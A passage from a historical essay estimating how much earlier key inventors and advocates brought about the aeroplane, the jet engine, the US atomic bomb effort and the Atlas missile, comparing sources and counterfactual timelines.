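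Other people in the audience missed it too. Captain Ferdinand Ferber had already built gliders loosely based on the Wrights', according to *The French Connection*, and Chanute's talk brought him allies. One was Ernest Archdeacon, a rich lawyer. Chanute published plans of the Wrights' 1902 machine that August, and Archdeacon had a glider built from them. The builders modified it "to suit French ideas", according to an editors' note to Chanute's correspondence.

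The French results were poor. In October 1903 Wright had reported a glide of 43 seconds. The following April Chanute passed on news from France that Ferber had managed 9 metres and his pupil Gabriel Voisin had once hovered for 5¼ seconds. Archdeacon's second glider, of 1905, kept the Wrights' biplane wings and front elevator but added a tailplane and fins for stability, according to *Ernest Archdeacon*. The French were still looking for a machine that would balance itself. L'Aérophile printed the details of the Wrights' French patent in January 1906, but most of its readers made no use of them.

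The French delay is strong evidence that the Wrights' insight was hard to replace. The French had the idea of warping the wings and a drawing of the mechanism, but they lacked the view of flying that made warping important and the practice that would have taught them its importance. They were years behind the Wrights, though someone judging only by the documents available in Paris would have expected a gap of months.

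It also means that three years probably understates how long Europe would have taken without the Wrights. Chanute's talk had revived interest in gliding and powered aircraft in a club that had cared mainly about balloons. The talk also set off a race. A note to another letter from Chanute (1903) records that Ferber appealed to his countrymen to unite and stop the aeroplane from being perfected in America. Santos-Dumont turned to aeroplanes after hearing about the Wrights at St Louis in 1904, according to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company. The three-year figure is hardly affected by the usual problem of rivals giving up when they hear they have lost, because many of the French did not believe the reports.

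Some features of early European aeroplanes came from sources other than the Wrights. Voisin and Santos-Dumont took their box-shaped wings from the kites of Lawrence Hargrave, an Australian. Trajan Vuia, a Romanian in Paris, hopped 12 metres in March 1906 in a monoplane with its propeller at the front, a layout unlike the Wrights'. Blériot was trying movable wing-tip surfaces in 1908 before he saw Wilbur fly.

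After Le Mans, French builders borrowed from the Wrights much more effectively. In the autumn of 1908 Farman fitted his biplane with ailerons, hinged flaps that do the same job as wing warping. The machine Blériot flew across the Channel had warping wings. French builders also replaced crude paddle-like propellers with carefully shaped wooden ones. They kept their own tails, wheels and engines, so the successful aeroplanes of 1909 combined the Wrights' work with French work. Judging by Blériot's experiments, the French would have reached good roll control by themselves a year or two later, though that is only a guess.

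### Historians and the case for shared invention

The English historian Charles Gibbs-Smith made the fullest case for the Wrights' influence. In *Rebirth of European aviation 1902-1908* (1974), he argued that news of their gliders revived European aviation when it had nearly died out, and that the French then copied the shape of the machines without understanding how they were controlled. Philip Jarrett argued something similar in a 2003 lecture and described the demonstrations of 1908 as a second stimulus. The American historian Tom Crouch gives more space to the engineers around Chanute and Langley, but still argues that the brothers' own engineering set them apart.

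French accounts have often chosen other achievements as the end point. Some honour Clément Ader, whose steam-driven Éole left the ground in October 1890 and travelled 185 feet at a height of eight inches, with no means of keeping its balance. Others, like many Brazilians, point out that Santos-Dumont took off on wheels in front of official witnesses, while the Wrights used a rail and, from September 1904, a catapult. Ader's hop has little to do with practical flying. The objection about wheels is more reasonable, since an aeroplane that needs a launching tower is less useful, but it does little to diminish the Wrights' 38-minute flight.

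The economist Peter Meyer gives less weight to any individual. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) compares early aviation with open-source software, in which programmers share and copy one another's work. Experimenters published their results, visited each other and treated patents as publications instead of property. Meyer's conference work *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (2025) finds that aeronautical patents grew by 5–7% a year up to 1905, about as fast as patents in general, and then rose sharply. A wave of aeroplane firms appeared in 1908.

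The Wrights benefited from other people's research. In 1899 Wilbur Wright, then an unknown bicycle maker, wrote to the Smithsonian, which sent him four pamphlets and a reading list that included Chanute's survey and Langley's experiments. The following year he told Chanute that the problem was "too great for one man alone and unaided to solve in secret".

Without that shared knowledge the brothers would surely have taken longer. But Langley, Ferber and Archdeacon had the same literature, and two of them had the Wrights' own designs. Meyer's account explains why so many people could attempt the problem around 1900 much better than it explains why the Wrights were three years ahead. The surge in patents he describes followed public flights, not the Wrights' first powered flights in December 1903, which suggests that other inventors responded to what they could see.

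### Why the lead bought little

The Wrights took their machine apart after October 1905 and did not fly again until the spring of 1908. According to American Heritage, they feared that public flights would reveal too much to rivals. Wilbur had once made no secret of his plans, but now he would not show the aeroplane to a buyer before agreeing on its purchase, according to a letter to Chanute (Wright, 1905). Another letter from Wright says he worried that anyone who saw it would think it easy to copy.

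This made it hard to sell. The brothers offered their machine to the US government in January 1905, and officials replied that it did not appear ready for practical operation, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wilbur and Orville Wright* recounts. The War Department had recently paid for Langley's failure and would not pay for another flying machine without seeing it first. The Wrights also asked the French government for a million francs. Wilbur later insisted that halving the price would have changed nothing, and he may have been right, since buyers doubted that the machine flew. By the time the US Army accepted their bid of $25,000 in February 1908, Farman had flown his circle.

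Meanwhile, the Europeans had advantages that did not come from the Wrights. Archdeacon and the oil magnate Henri Deutsch de la Meurthe offered 50,000 francs for the first circular flight of one kilometre. Léon Levavasseur's Antoinette engines produced 24 or 50 horsepower, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, enough to lift aircraft with inefficient wings and propellers. Competitions gave builders an income and a reason to fly where others could learn from them.

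Once the Wrights had a working aeroplane, how soon it came into regular use depended on demonstrations, buyers and factories. They had invented it about three years early, but they spent most of that time negotiating. A pair who invented the same machine in 1907 and demonstrated it immediately might have brought it into use just as soon.

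## Whittle, von Ohain and the jet engine

Unlike the Wrights, who would not show their working aeroplane, Frank Whittle showed his design widely but had trouble finding anyone to pay to build it. He thought of the turbojet in 1929, as a young pilot in the Royal Air Force (RAF), and the RAF had no jet fighter in service until 1944. His admirers blame the Air Ministry, the department that ran the RAF, for about five of those fifteen years. Hans von Ohain started later in Germany, had better backing and flew a jet first, so his work gives some idea of what Whittle could have done with more money.

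### How a turbojet works

A compressor squeezes incoming air to several times its original pressure, and fuel burning in the air heats it. The hot gas spins a turbine, a bladed wheel on the same shaft as the compressor, then leaves through a nozzle as a fast jet that pushes the aircraft forward.

The gas turbine was an old idea, which John Barber had patented in 1791, but engineers had wanted it to turn a shaft. The compressor uses most of the turbine's power, so if both machines waste too much energy, none is left to turn the shaft. Burning more fuel gives the turbine more energy, but it also makes the gas hotter, and spinning metal blades weaken as they heat up.

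A simplified calculation shows how narrow the margin was between the energy the turbine could supply and the energy the compressor needed. Both are expressed here as a temperature change in each kilogram of air. If air enters at temperature T₁, gas reaches the turbine at T₃ and the pressure ratio is r, the compressor needs T₁(r^0.286 − 1)/c and the turbine can supply t·T₃(1 − r^−0.286), where c and t are the efficiencies of the compressor and turbine. According to *Early years*, a sympathetic account of Whittle's career, he first estimated a pressure ratio of 4 and a turbine temperature of 800 kelvins, or about 530°C.

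| Conditions | Compressor needs (K) | Turbine can supply (K) | Surplus (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level (288 K), compressor 65% efficient, turbine 70%, gas at 800 K | 215 | 183 | −32 |
| The same, with gas at 1,000 K | 215 | 229 | 14 |
| Sea level, both 80% efficient, gas at 800 K | 175 | 209 | 34 |
| Stratosphere (217 K), both 80% efficient, gas at 800 K | 132 | 209 | 77 |

With the poorer components, an engine at 800 K could not keep itself running at sea level. Either better components or better metals would have been enough to keep it running, but engineers had neither in 1930.

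Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, explained why he was more hopeful than most. He believed designers could greatly improve compressors and turbines, and he saw that aircraft suited them unusually well. Cold air at high altitude takes less work to compress, and the aircraft's forward speed does some of the compression efficiently before the air reaches the engine. A jet's turbine has to drive only the compressor, so the rest of the expansion takes place in the nozzle, without the turbine's losses.

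### Two engines

In 1929 Whittle's commanding officer arranged for him to present the idea at the Air Ministry. There he met A. A. Griffith of the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's aeronautical research centre. In 1926 Griffith had proposed using a gas turbine to drive a propeller. The Ministry turned Whittle down in writing because compressors and turbines were not yet good enough. Griffith probably wrote the reply, which added that the gas turbine "will almost certainly be developed into a successful engine". Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, cites this prediction against those who remember only the refusal.

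Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930. He approached several firms that year, during an industrial depression, but none was interested. He gave up hope of building the engine and let the patent lapse by not paying the renewal fee. In May 1935 two former RAF officers, Rolf Dudley Williams and J. C. B. Tinling, offered to find backers. An investment bank put up £2,000, and their company, Power Jets, began in March 1936.

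Power Jets ordered an engine from British Thomson-Houston, a maker of steam turbines. Whittle wanted a single-stage compressor with a pressure ratio of 4, though he knew of none that had passed 2.5. He also wanted an efficiency of 80%, while most engineers expected 65% at best. The engine first ran on 12 April 1937 and immediately accelerated out of control because fuel had collected in the combustion chamber. By August it had reached 13,600 revolutions per minute, against a design speed of 17,750, but combustion was poor and the compressor performed far below expectations.

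Von Ohain began thinking about jet propulsion in 1933, as a physics student at Göttingen. He paid a mechanic, Max Hahn, to build a model, which ran only with help from an electric motor. One of von Ohain's professors recommended him to Ernst Heinkel, an aircraft manufacturer who wanted to start making engines, and Heinkel hired von Ohain and Hahn in the spring of 1936. They put off the problem of combustion by running their first engine on hydrogen, which burns easily. The Heinkel He 178, powered by a later von Ohain engine, made the world's first turbojet flight on 27 August 1939.

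Von Ohain's engines never went into mass production. Germany instead mass-produced the Junkers 004, which powered the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter. Anselm Franz's group at Junkers, a rival firm, began work on the engine in 1939 and designed it to be as simple as possible.

| Event | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application | January 1930 | 1935 |
| Money to build an engine | March 1936 | Spring 1936 |
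| First run | 12 April 1937, on liquid fuel | March or September 1937, on hydrogen |
| First flight of a jet aircraft | 15 May 1941, Gloster E.28/39 | 27 August 1939, Heinkel He 178 |
| First jet-powered flight of the fighter that entered service | March 1943, Gloster Meteor | July 1942, Messerschmitt Me 262 |
| Fighter in service | July 1944 | October 1944 |

The dates come mainly from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) and the University of Cambridge chronology, which Whittle's son Ian compiled. They give different dates for von Ohain's first engine run. Von Ohain put it in March 1937 and Heinkel put it in September, so either Whittle or von Ohain may have been first. Whittle ran an engine on liquid fuel about eleven months before von Ohain did.

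### The case for five lost years

Walter Boyne's five years, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, roughly match the time between the Air Ministry's refusal and the arrival of Whittle's backers. Others go further. Jones thinks that Britain could have had jet fighters by September 1939, and Whittle's biographer John Golley, quoted in History News Network's *Britain could have won the war in 1942*, thinks they would have won the war by 1942. The argument needs three premises:

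- Engineers could have built a useful turbojet soon after 1930, or could have developed the metals and compressors for one.
- Whittle was short of money between 1930 and 1936, and of nothing else.
- The years gained at the start would have survived all the later work, up to squadron service.

Jones concedes that the materials did not exist in 1929, but says Whittle knew they would appear once somebody needed them. Some probably would have, because metallurgists work on what customers ask for, and a funded jet programme would have created demand for heat-resistant steel years earlier. But new alloys that let turbine blades last more than 25 hours became available only in mid-1942, three years after serious British funding began. Power Jets took a little over eight years to get from its first £2,000 to a squadron of Meteors. Starting in January 1930, the same process would have produced the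 Meteor in the spring of 1938, but only if the alloys of 1942 had been ready by 1936.

The German engine weakens the objection about metals but doesn't remove it. Junkers was short of nickel, and its production engine, the 004B, needed replacing after 25 hours. Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, argues that this was good enough, since an average Messerschmitt 109 on the Eastern Front lasted only 65 hours before the Luftwaffe lost it or wrote it off. So a wartime air force could use jets made from mediocre metals. But Junkers relied on hollow, cooled turbine blades that took years to develop, and a peacetime air force would hardly have accepted an engine that lasted only 25 hours.

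Compressors are a stronger reason to doubt the claim. The Ministry had said in 1929 that they needed great improvement, and Whittle's tests in 1937 showed that they still did. Boyne accuses Griffith of a conflict of interest, and *Early years* suggests that he feared being told to work on Whittle's engine instead of his own. He may have been jealous, but W. J. Stern of the Air Ministry's laboratory had raised the same two objections in 1920, before Griffith had a turbine of his own.

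The Ministry is easier to criticise for what it did next. It had identified the parts that needed improving, but it let the RAE drop its gas-turbine research in 1930, even though Stern himself had recommended building a turbine to Griffith's design to test the theory. The RAE did not resume the research until 1936 or 1937. A small compressor programme in those years would have cost little and helped any gas turbine, whoever designed it, and it might have saved Whittle much of his later trouble.

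### What money could buy

The Ministry gave Whittle some support. It revived a discontinued scheme to send him to Cambridge University, then allowed him an extra year there, which he later said was really a device to let him work on the engine. It also held an interest in Power Jets from the start, through shares in Whittle's name. Nahum calls the company almost "a surrogate official project". But in October 1936 the Ministry turned down the company's request for a research grant, and it officially allowed Whittle six hours a week for the work.

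The first engines cost little in either country, about $30,000 for Whittle's and $20,000 for von Ohain's. Heinkel then immediately started on a flight engine and an aircraft for it, while Power Jets got $5,000 from the government and kept rebuilding its existing engine. By Whittle's account, at least half of that engine was so worn in 1938 that it should have been scrapped. He had also wanted to test the compressor, combustion chamber and turbine separately, but had given that up as too slow and expensive.

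Whittle and von Ohain found backers within weeks of each other, and von Ohain's engine flew about 20 months before Whittle's. That gap is a reasonable estimate of how much time Heinkel's money and workshops saved in reaching a first flight, but it makes the German engine look better than it was. The He 178 made two flights of six minutes each, according to the University of Cambridge chronology, while Whittle's engine flew for ten hours before anyone opened it for inspection.

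In the summer of 1939, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research saw Whittle's engine running well and agreed to fund a version for flight. The E.28/39 flew less than two years later, and the Meteor took another three years. Rover, the car company that the government chose to manufacture the engine, quarrelled with Whittle, and in July 1942 its engines were too weak to get a Meteor off the ground. Rolls-Royce took over in 1943. Nahum thinks the government was too indulgent to Power Jets for too long and should have had one competent engine firm do the whole development. In his view, the wartime delays came more from management than from neglect.

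Junkers also took about five years, from a new start in 1939 to service in late 1944. It later claimed to have spent 15.2 million marks developing the 004 engine, which Budrass converts to £1.4 million. Power Jets received £1.3 million from the government between 1939 and the end of 1943. Two quite different, well-funded organisations took about the same time, which suggests that the job required close to five years.

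If the Ministry had been as generous in 1936 as it was in 1939, a British jet might have reached squadrons up to three years earlier, in 1941. The actual gain would have been smaller, because Power Jets was still learning about combustion and compressors in those three years, and the better alloys would probably still have been late. Judging by the dates, I find it plausible that Britain lost one or two years after 1936, but not that it lost five after 1930.

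### Established firms and the RAE

Some historians think that the dispute over Whittle's treatment gives him too much importance. In *The development and production of turbojet aero-engines*, Hermione Giffard (2022) treats the jet as a product of the existing engine industry and focuses on production instead of the inventors. In Britain, Rolls-Royce and de Havilland turned the turbojet into a reliable machine. They had built 745 by the end of the war, and German firms had built almost 6,500, many of them with slave labour. Giffard concludes that the work of Whittle and von Ohain "failed to have lasting consequences", and that the RAE group which Griffith inspired did more to shape the turbojet's future. Mortimer quotes this conclusion with disbelief in *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*.

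She has a good case about the later engines. Whittle used a centrifugal compressor, which flings air outwards from a spinning disc. Griffith favoured the axial type, in which air passes straight through rows of small blades. In his 1926 theory, he explained that existing axial compressors wasted energy because their blades were stalled, like a wing at too steep an angle, and that designers should treat each blade as a wing. Nahum traces the main postwar Rolls-Royce engines back to that theory through the RAE's wartime work.

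The reply is that Whittle got the RAE started. Mortimer says the founding of Power Jets spurred the RAE into gas-turbine research, and that the RAE worked on an engine to drive a propeller until 1939, when it decided in favour of a turbojet. The best testimony is a letter that Lord Kings Norton wrote in 1947 for the commission that decided how much to pay wartime inventors, which he reproduces in *A Wrack Behind*. He said that Whittle's success had inspired the RAE and its industrial partner, Metropolitan-Vickers, to switch to jets, and that de Havilland would not have designed its engine without the stimulus and information that Whittle provided. Kings Norton was a friend of Whittle's, and the letter helped to win Whittle £100,000. But he was specific about who had influenced whom, and the order of events fits his account.

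Giffard's evidence about production is compatible with Kings Norton's about influence. The established firms could do things that Power Jets couldn't, and they did them sooner because Power Jets had shown them a running engine. De Havilland started in 1941 with access to all of Power Jets' results and had engines flying in a Meteor by March 1943, three months before Whittle's own type of engine flew in one.

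Budrass also objects that Giffard's own evidence contains many cases where British firms and officials failed to see how much the jet mattered. That fits an older explanation by the historian Edward Constant. By about 1930, researchers studying high-speed airflow had predicted that propellers would lose efficiency near the speed of sound, though they still worked well at the speeds of the day. Constant calls such a predicted failure a "presumptive anomaly", and argues that the few people who acted on this one knew aerodynamics but worked outside the engine industry. Nahum finds officials more open-minded than Constant does, and cites the piston-engine expert Harry Ricardo, who wrote in 1940 that turbines would eventually prove more reliable. But by then Ricardo could have known that Whittle's engine ran.

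### Whether von Ohain knew Whittle's patent

Our estimate of how far ahead Whittle was depends on whether von Ohain worked independently. If he did, somebody else was only about four years behind with the idea. If he started from Whittle's patent, his work is no evidence of how long the jet engine would have taken without Whittle.

The Air Ministry did not classify Whittle's patent, and it became public in April 1931. According to the University of Cambridge chronology, the German trade commission in London bought copies and distributed them to research institutes and manufacturers. Mortimer adds that details reached Göttingen shortly before von Ohain began studying aerodynamics there in 1932, and supposes that his professors must have talked about them. Golley says the patent made von Ohain's work "significantly easier".

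Wright State University Libraries' *A Birthday, One Hundred Years Ago* (2011), by contrast, reports that von Ohain learned of Whittle's patent when he applied for his own, which the German authorities granted because the two designs differed significantly. It adds that when the men met after the war, they concluded that they had worked independently. Boyne likewise says that von Ohain knew of other people's patents but did not draw on them, because he preferred to work out his own ideas before looking at anyone else's.

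The evidence for copying shows that von Ohain could have seen Whittle's patent before 1933, but not that he did. The evidence against it is mostly his own word, though Whittle, who had every reason to object, accepted it. Von Ohain did know of the patent by the time he was building engines for Heinkel, so claims that he knew nothing of it are overstated. The patent also had little effect elsewhere. If German firms had copies in 1931, none is recorded as starting a turbojet for about four years. French readers of the Wrights' patent had similarly done little with it.

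### Which date Whittle moved

Whittle had the idea of a turbojet about four years before von Ohain, but this lead made little difference while nobody was building one. By 1937, when both men had running engines, his lead was only months.

Whittle's effect on service dates differed by country. Kings Norton thought Britain would have had jets without him, but "much later", after enemy jets had forced the idea on the country. He also estimated that Britain led other countries technically by two years or more, but that lead doesn't measure the time Whittle saved. If the RAE would have turned to the turbojet in 1939 without Whittle's example, a British jet fighter might still have arrived at about the end of the war. But the RAE seems to have turned to it because of Whittle, so a delay of several years is more likely.

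The American evidence is clearer. General Electric received Whittle's engine and drawings in October 1941, and an aircraft powered by its version of the engine flew a year later. Two other American firms worked without Whittle's engine or drawings. Northrop started in January 1940, but the Navy made it build a turbine to drive a propeller, which was harder, and the turbine first ran with a propeller in December 1944. Lockheed began designing a true jet at the end of 1940, but its engine would not start. Whittle's work therefore brought the first American jet flight forward by at least two years, and probably more.

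Germany's programme would have gone ahead much as it did, unless Junkers learned something from the patent that nobody has recorded. By the dates in the Cambridge chronology, the first jet fighter in service would then have been the Me 262 in October 1944, three months after the Meteor actually entered service.

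## Scientists who got projects started sooner

Whittle spent years looking for funding for his jet engine. An advocate who gets a project funded saves the time between its actual start and the date when something else would have persuaded the same sponsors. This time is hard to estimate because sponsors usually agree when the evidence is already strong, and strong evidence attracts other advocates who might have persuaded them too. The American decisions to build an atomic bomb and an intercontinental missile are documented well enough for a rough estimate.

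### From Einstein's letter to an all-out effort

In the summer of 1939 Szilard drafted a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build extremely powerful bombs, and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. Nagamiya dates the letter 2 August. That October Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, head of the government's standards laboratory. The committee recommended its first purchases on 1 November. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account, Briggs reported on 20 February 1940 that the $6,000 for these purchases had come through.

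Without the letter, the US government would probably have taken an interest by the spring of 1940. When the committee met on 28 April, it had learned that the Germans had assigned a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin to uranium research. The letter therefore brought official involvement forward by perhaps six months. It is very unlikely to have brought the bomb forward by as much, because the committee was slow and had only $6,000 to spend.

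Scientists had more trouble getting money than getting a committee. In June 1940 a group of scientists under the chemist Harold Urey recommended spending about $500,000 on a large test of a chain reaction in uranium and graphite. Szilard (1944) recounts in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* that officials dissolved the group after one meeting because some members, including him, were not long-standing American citizens. The physicist Eugene Wigner then withdrew from the work for about six months.

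The evidence that eventually persuaded the Americans came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of pure uranium-235 would explode even if nothing slowed the neutrons down. An aircraft could carry a bomb that used so little uranium. Most physicists had thought that a bomb would need tons of natural uranium.

They were estimating the critical mass, the smallest amount that can keep a chain reaction going. The radius of a sphere of that mass is proportional to the distance a neutron travels before it causes another fission, so the mass rises with the cube of that distance. If the true distance is 1.8 times the assumed one, the true critical mass is nearly six times the estimate (1.8³). Early figures were bound to be rough, but even allowing for a large error, the bomb would be much smaller than anyone had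 expected.

This was only a calculation, but it gave advocates a much better case. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to check it. In July 1941, a draft of the committee's report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the British put the critical mass at ten kilograms and thought a bomb could be ready in about two years.

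In August the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, also from Birmingham, visited the United States and described the British findings to the Uranium Committee. Samuel Allison, a member, was surprised that Briggs had kept them from the committee. Oliphant said that a bomb would cost $25 million, which Britain could not afford. He won over Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, then met Bush, Fermi and James Conant, Bush's deputy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* repeats the common view that Oliphant was the "catalyst" for the American effort.

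Bush, however, had received the report before Oliphant arrived. By the Department of Energy's account, he and Conant went to work immediately, strengthening the Uranium Committee and asking the National Academy of Sciences for another review, with specific instructions to examine the critical mass. A better reason to credit Oliphant is that Conant changed his mind. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014), Conant had been urging Bush to shelve uranium until after the war. Lawrence and the physicist Arthur Compton persuaded him otherwise in September. But the Academy's review, which Compton led, confirmed the British conclusion in November. Conant would then have had the same evidence from Americans, so Oliphant probably saved two or three months at most.

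Bush sent the review to Roosevelt on 27 November. Roosevelt did not reply until 19 January 1942, but he had already told Bush in October to press on with the research. According to Smyth, Conant announced an all-out effort on 18 December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war.

Much of what persuaded these men was too optimistic. The bomb took four years from the MAUD report, twice the British estimate, and Oliphant's figure of $25 million was about a seventieth of what the United States spent in the three years from the autumn of 1942. In the summer of 1942, theorists at Berkeley found that a gun-type bomb would need up to six times the critical mass given by some earlier estimates (Lewis, 2021, *Trinity by the Numbers*). The British had also dismissed plutonium and the electromagnetic method of separating uranium, both of which the Manhattan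 Project ended up using. If the MAUD Committee had forecast the cost and the date correctly, Conant might well have stuck to his plan to wait.

### What Szilard thought secrecy cost

Szilard believed that the Americans should have reached the British conclusion on their own. At Columbia University, he and Fermi studied fission while Urey worked on separating uranium-235. Whether a small bomb was practical depended on both, but from the autumn of 1940 security rules restricted what the two groups could tell each other. In 1939 Szilard and a colleague had measured how readily uranium-235 undergoes fission. Szilard wrote in a February 1944 memorandum that if Urey had known the result, and had expected the government to pay for separation, the simple calculation that followed would certainly have been done.

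After the war, Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalisation, the practice of telling scientists only what their own task required, had delayed the bomb by eighteen months (Leviero 1945, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*). He thought that if the Americans had recognised the possibility of a small bomb in the autumn of 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. The Associated Press quoted his best guess for when they would have had them as "about the spring of 1944".

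The eighteen-month estimate is hard to reconcile with his own chronology. Bush received the British result about nine months after the autumn of 1940, so getting it on time would have saved about nine months. The rest would have to come from delays in the later work.

Szilard's memorandum describes several such delays but gives a length for only one that he attributed to compartmentalisation. He and Edward Teller were not allowed to talk, and he thought the need to purify plutonium was recognised six months late as a result. He also counted four months lost with an unsuitable engineering contractor and five through moving an experimental reactor to Tennessee, but he blamed those on officials who ignored the scientists. The six-month delay may not have changed the finishing date, because extreme purity mattered mainly for the plutonium gun, which Los Alamos gave up less than five months after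 he wrote.

Secrecy also can't explain why the Columbia physicists missed the calculation. Szilard had his measurements in 1939 and was free to discuss separation with Urey until November 1940, eight months after Frisch and Peierls had finished. He was the person in America most likely to have done the calculation in their place, but he didn't do it. No one else in the country came close to doing it either, since by Lewis's account Americans had done little or no research on how neutrons spread through a mass of uranium before they saw the MAUD report.

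### The intercontinental missile

A ballistic missile fires its engines at the start of its flight and then coasts to its target. In January 1951 the US Air Force hired the aircraft company Convair to study one with a range of 5,000 nautical miles, which became the Atlas. According to *Ballistic Missiles* (Neufeld, 1990), the original requirement was that the missile carry an 8,000-pound warhead and that half of all shots land within 1,500 feet of the target. No guidance system of the time could achieve that accuracy.

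Thermonuclear weapons, which get most of their energy from fusing hydrogen, made the requirement unnecessary. The United States exploded the first one on 1 November 1952. It weighed 82 tons, but lighter designs were already under way. In March 1953 von Neumann and Teller told Air Force advisers that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could explode with the force of a million tons of TNT. Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, writes that this was fifty times the power of the fission warhead first planned for the Atlas.

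The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of blast damage grows with the cube root of its power. The cube root of 50 is about 3.7, so a miss of 1,500 feet with the old warhead did as much blast damage to the target as a miss of 5,500 feet, a little under a nautical mile, with the new one. A lighter warhead also allowed a smaller missile. General Bernard Schriever, who later ran the programme, told Congress that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed about a million pounds and needed seven engines. The Atlas that was eventually flown weighed a quarter as much and had three engines.

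| Date | Source of the requirement | Warhead (pounds) | Permitted miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1951 | Convair's contract | 8,000 | 1,500 feet |
| December 1952 | Advisory committee under Clark Millikan | 3,000 | 1 mile |
| 8 February 1954 | RAND, a research organisation working for the Air Force | 1,500 | 3,000 feet |
| 10 February 1954 | Von Neumann's committee | 1,500 | 2 to 3 nautical miles |

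Trevor Gardner, the Air Force Secretary's assistant for research, set up von Neumann's committee in October 1953. The committee's accuracy figure of two nautical miles was looser than the blast calculation can justify. A warhead would need a yield of about ten million tons of TNT, ten times what von Neumann had forecast, to do the same damage at that distance as the old warhead did at 1,500 feet. The committee must have expected larger bombs or accepted less damage to the target.

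The change in priority was just as large. In October 1953 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters, had approved a slow development plan with a fairly low priority. On 19 March 1954, five weeks after the committee reported, the Air Force Secretary ordered work to proceed on Gardner's plan to spend $1.5 billion over five years. On 14 May the Atlas received the Air Force's highest development priority.

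Schriever then set up the Western Development Division, an office on the West Coast. The committee had said the job was too big for Convair's existing organisation, and the Air Force hired the new Ramo-Wooldridge company to help manage it instead of leaving everything to one main contractor. Both of the company's founders had sat on the committee, and the arrangement angered the aircraft industry. According to Neufeld, Gardner also defended the cost of developing systems in parallel, as insurance against failure and a way to gain time through competition. A second missile, the Titan, went ahead alongside the Atlas. The Atlas first flew in 1957 and entered service in 1959, a year or more earlier than the committee had predicted. Management deserves the credit for that extra time, since the committee's advocacy had ended with the decision.

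Von Neumann himself contributed less than the committee as a whole. The RAND physicist Bruno Augenstein had finished his work in November 1953 and briefed senior officers in December. Teller could have made the same forecast about warheads. Gardner had publicly called for a more aggressive missile programme before he met von Neumann, and Gardner chose committee members who could influence sceptical officers. Von Neumann also headed the advisory panel that endorsed his own forecast in October 1953, so the panel's agreement with the committee was less independent than it looked. He contributed mostly authority, as he had when he endorsed implosion. Pat Hyland, another committee member, remembered that von Neumann's summing-up persuaded the committee that the Atlas had better prospects than the competing winged missiles.

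Historians disagree about how much persuading the Air Force needed. Edmund Beard called the warhead a "false issue" and blamed the delay on resistance in the Air Staff. Gainor replies that Beard overlooked the much greater power of thermonuclear bombs, and that earlier missiles would have been poor weapons. Gainor is more convincing about the years before 1952, because an enthusiastic advocate then would have got the Air Force to start on a missile four times too heavy. But the November 1952 test evidently wasn't enough to make the Air Force act quickly, since it took another sixteen months to decide, even with Gardner and von Neumann pushing for much of that time.

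### How long the next push might have taken

The counterfactual for the bomb is a history without the British calculation, since Oliphant would then have had nothing to bring to the United States. For the missile, it is a history without von Neumann's committee. The gaps below start on 18 December 1941 for the bomb and 19 March 1954 for the missile.

| Project | What might have started it instead | Approximate start | Gap |
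|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | American entry into the war | Spring 1942 | 3 months |
| Bomb | An American calculation of the critical mass | End of 1942 | 1 year |
| Bomb | Nothing before the end of the war | Mid-1945 or later | Over 3 years |
| Missile | Tests of lighter thermonuclear bombs, March to May 1954 | Early summer 1954 | 2 to 3 months |
| Missile | The same tests, followed by another sixteen months of hesitation | September 1955 | 18 months |
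| Missile | The Soviet satellite Sputnik, October 1957 | Late 1957 | 3½ years |

Entry into the war could have hurt the bomb project as easily as helped it, because other weapons that would be ready sooner also needed physicists. A convincing American calculation would more likely have triggered the project. Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley took from December 1941 to the following summer to produce one, even with the British theory to build on. Without that theory, a reasonable guess is that the group would have finished at the end of 1942. The bomb itself would have been delayed by less than the full year if Fermi's experiments had continued in the meantime, so Frisch, Peierls and the MAUD Committee together may have saved between six months and a year.

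Sputnik is best treated as the outer limit on how long the missile project could have been delayed. The bomb tests of 1954 removed the main technical doubt, and the first of them, on 1 March, was nearly three times as powerful as predicted. Gardner would have used that result with or without a committee. The project would probably have been delayed by a few months to a year if the committee had never met, and perhaps not at all if it had met under another chairman.

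RAND estimated that an accelerated programme could produce a working missile before 1960, five years sooner than the existing plan. Those five years came from the money, the priority and the lighter warhead, so the committee should be credited only with the months by which it brought these forward, not with the full five years.

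## What von Neumann added to the implosion bomb

In the missile programme von Neumann mainly lent his authority to a case that other people had prepared. Ten years earlier, he had done important calculations himself for the atomic bomb, and Blair's claim that he speeded up the bomb by at least a year is based on that work. But Los Alamos already had an implosion programme when he first visited in September 1943, so the time he saved depends on how that programme would have developed without him.

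### Implosion before his visit

Richard Tolman, a Caltech professor who helped direct American weapons research, proposed implosion as early as 1942, according to *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (Brown and Borovina, 2021). He suggested crushing a hollow sphere of uranium or plutonium into a critical mass, but this looked so difficult that few physicists paid attention. In the introductory lectures at Los Alamos in April 1943, Robert Serber listed implosion among "various other shooting arrangements" that nobody had yet analysed carefully, as Robert Seidel recounts in *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'*.

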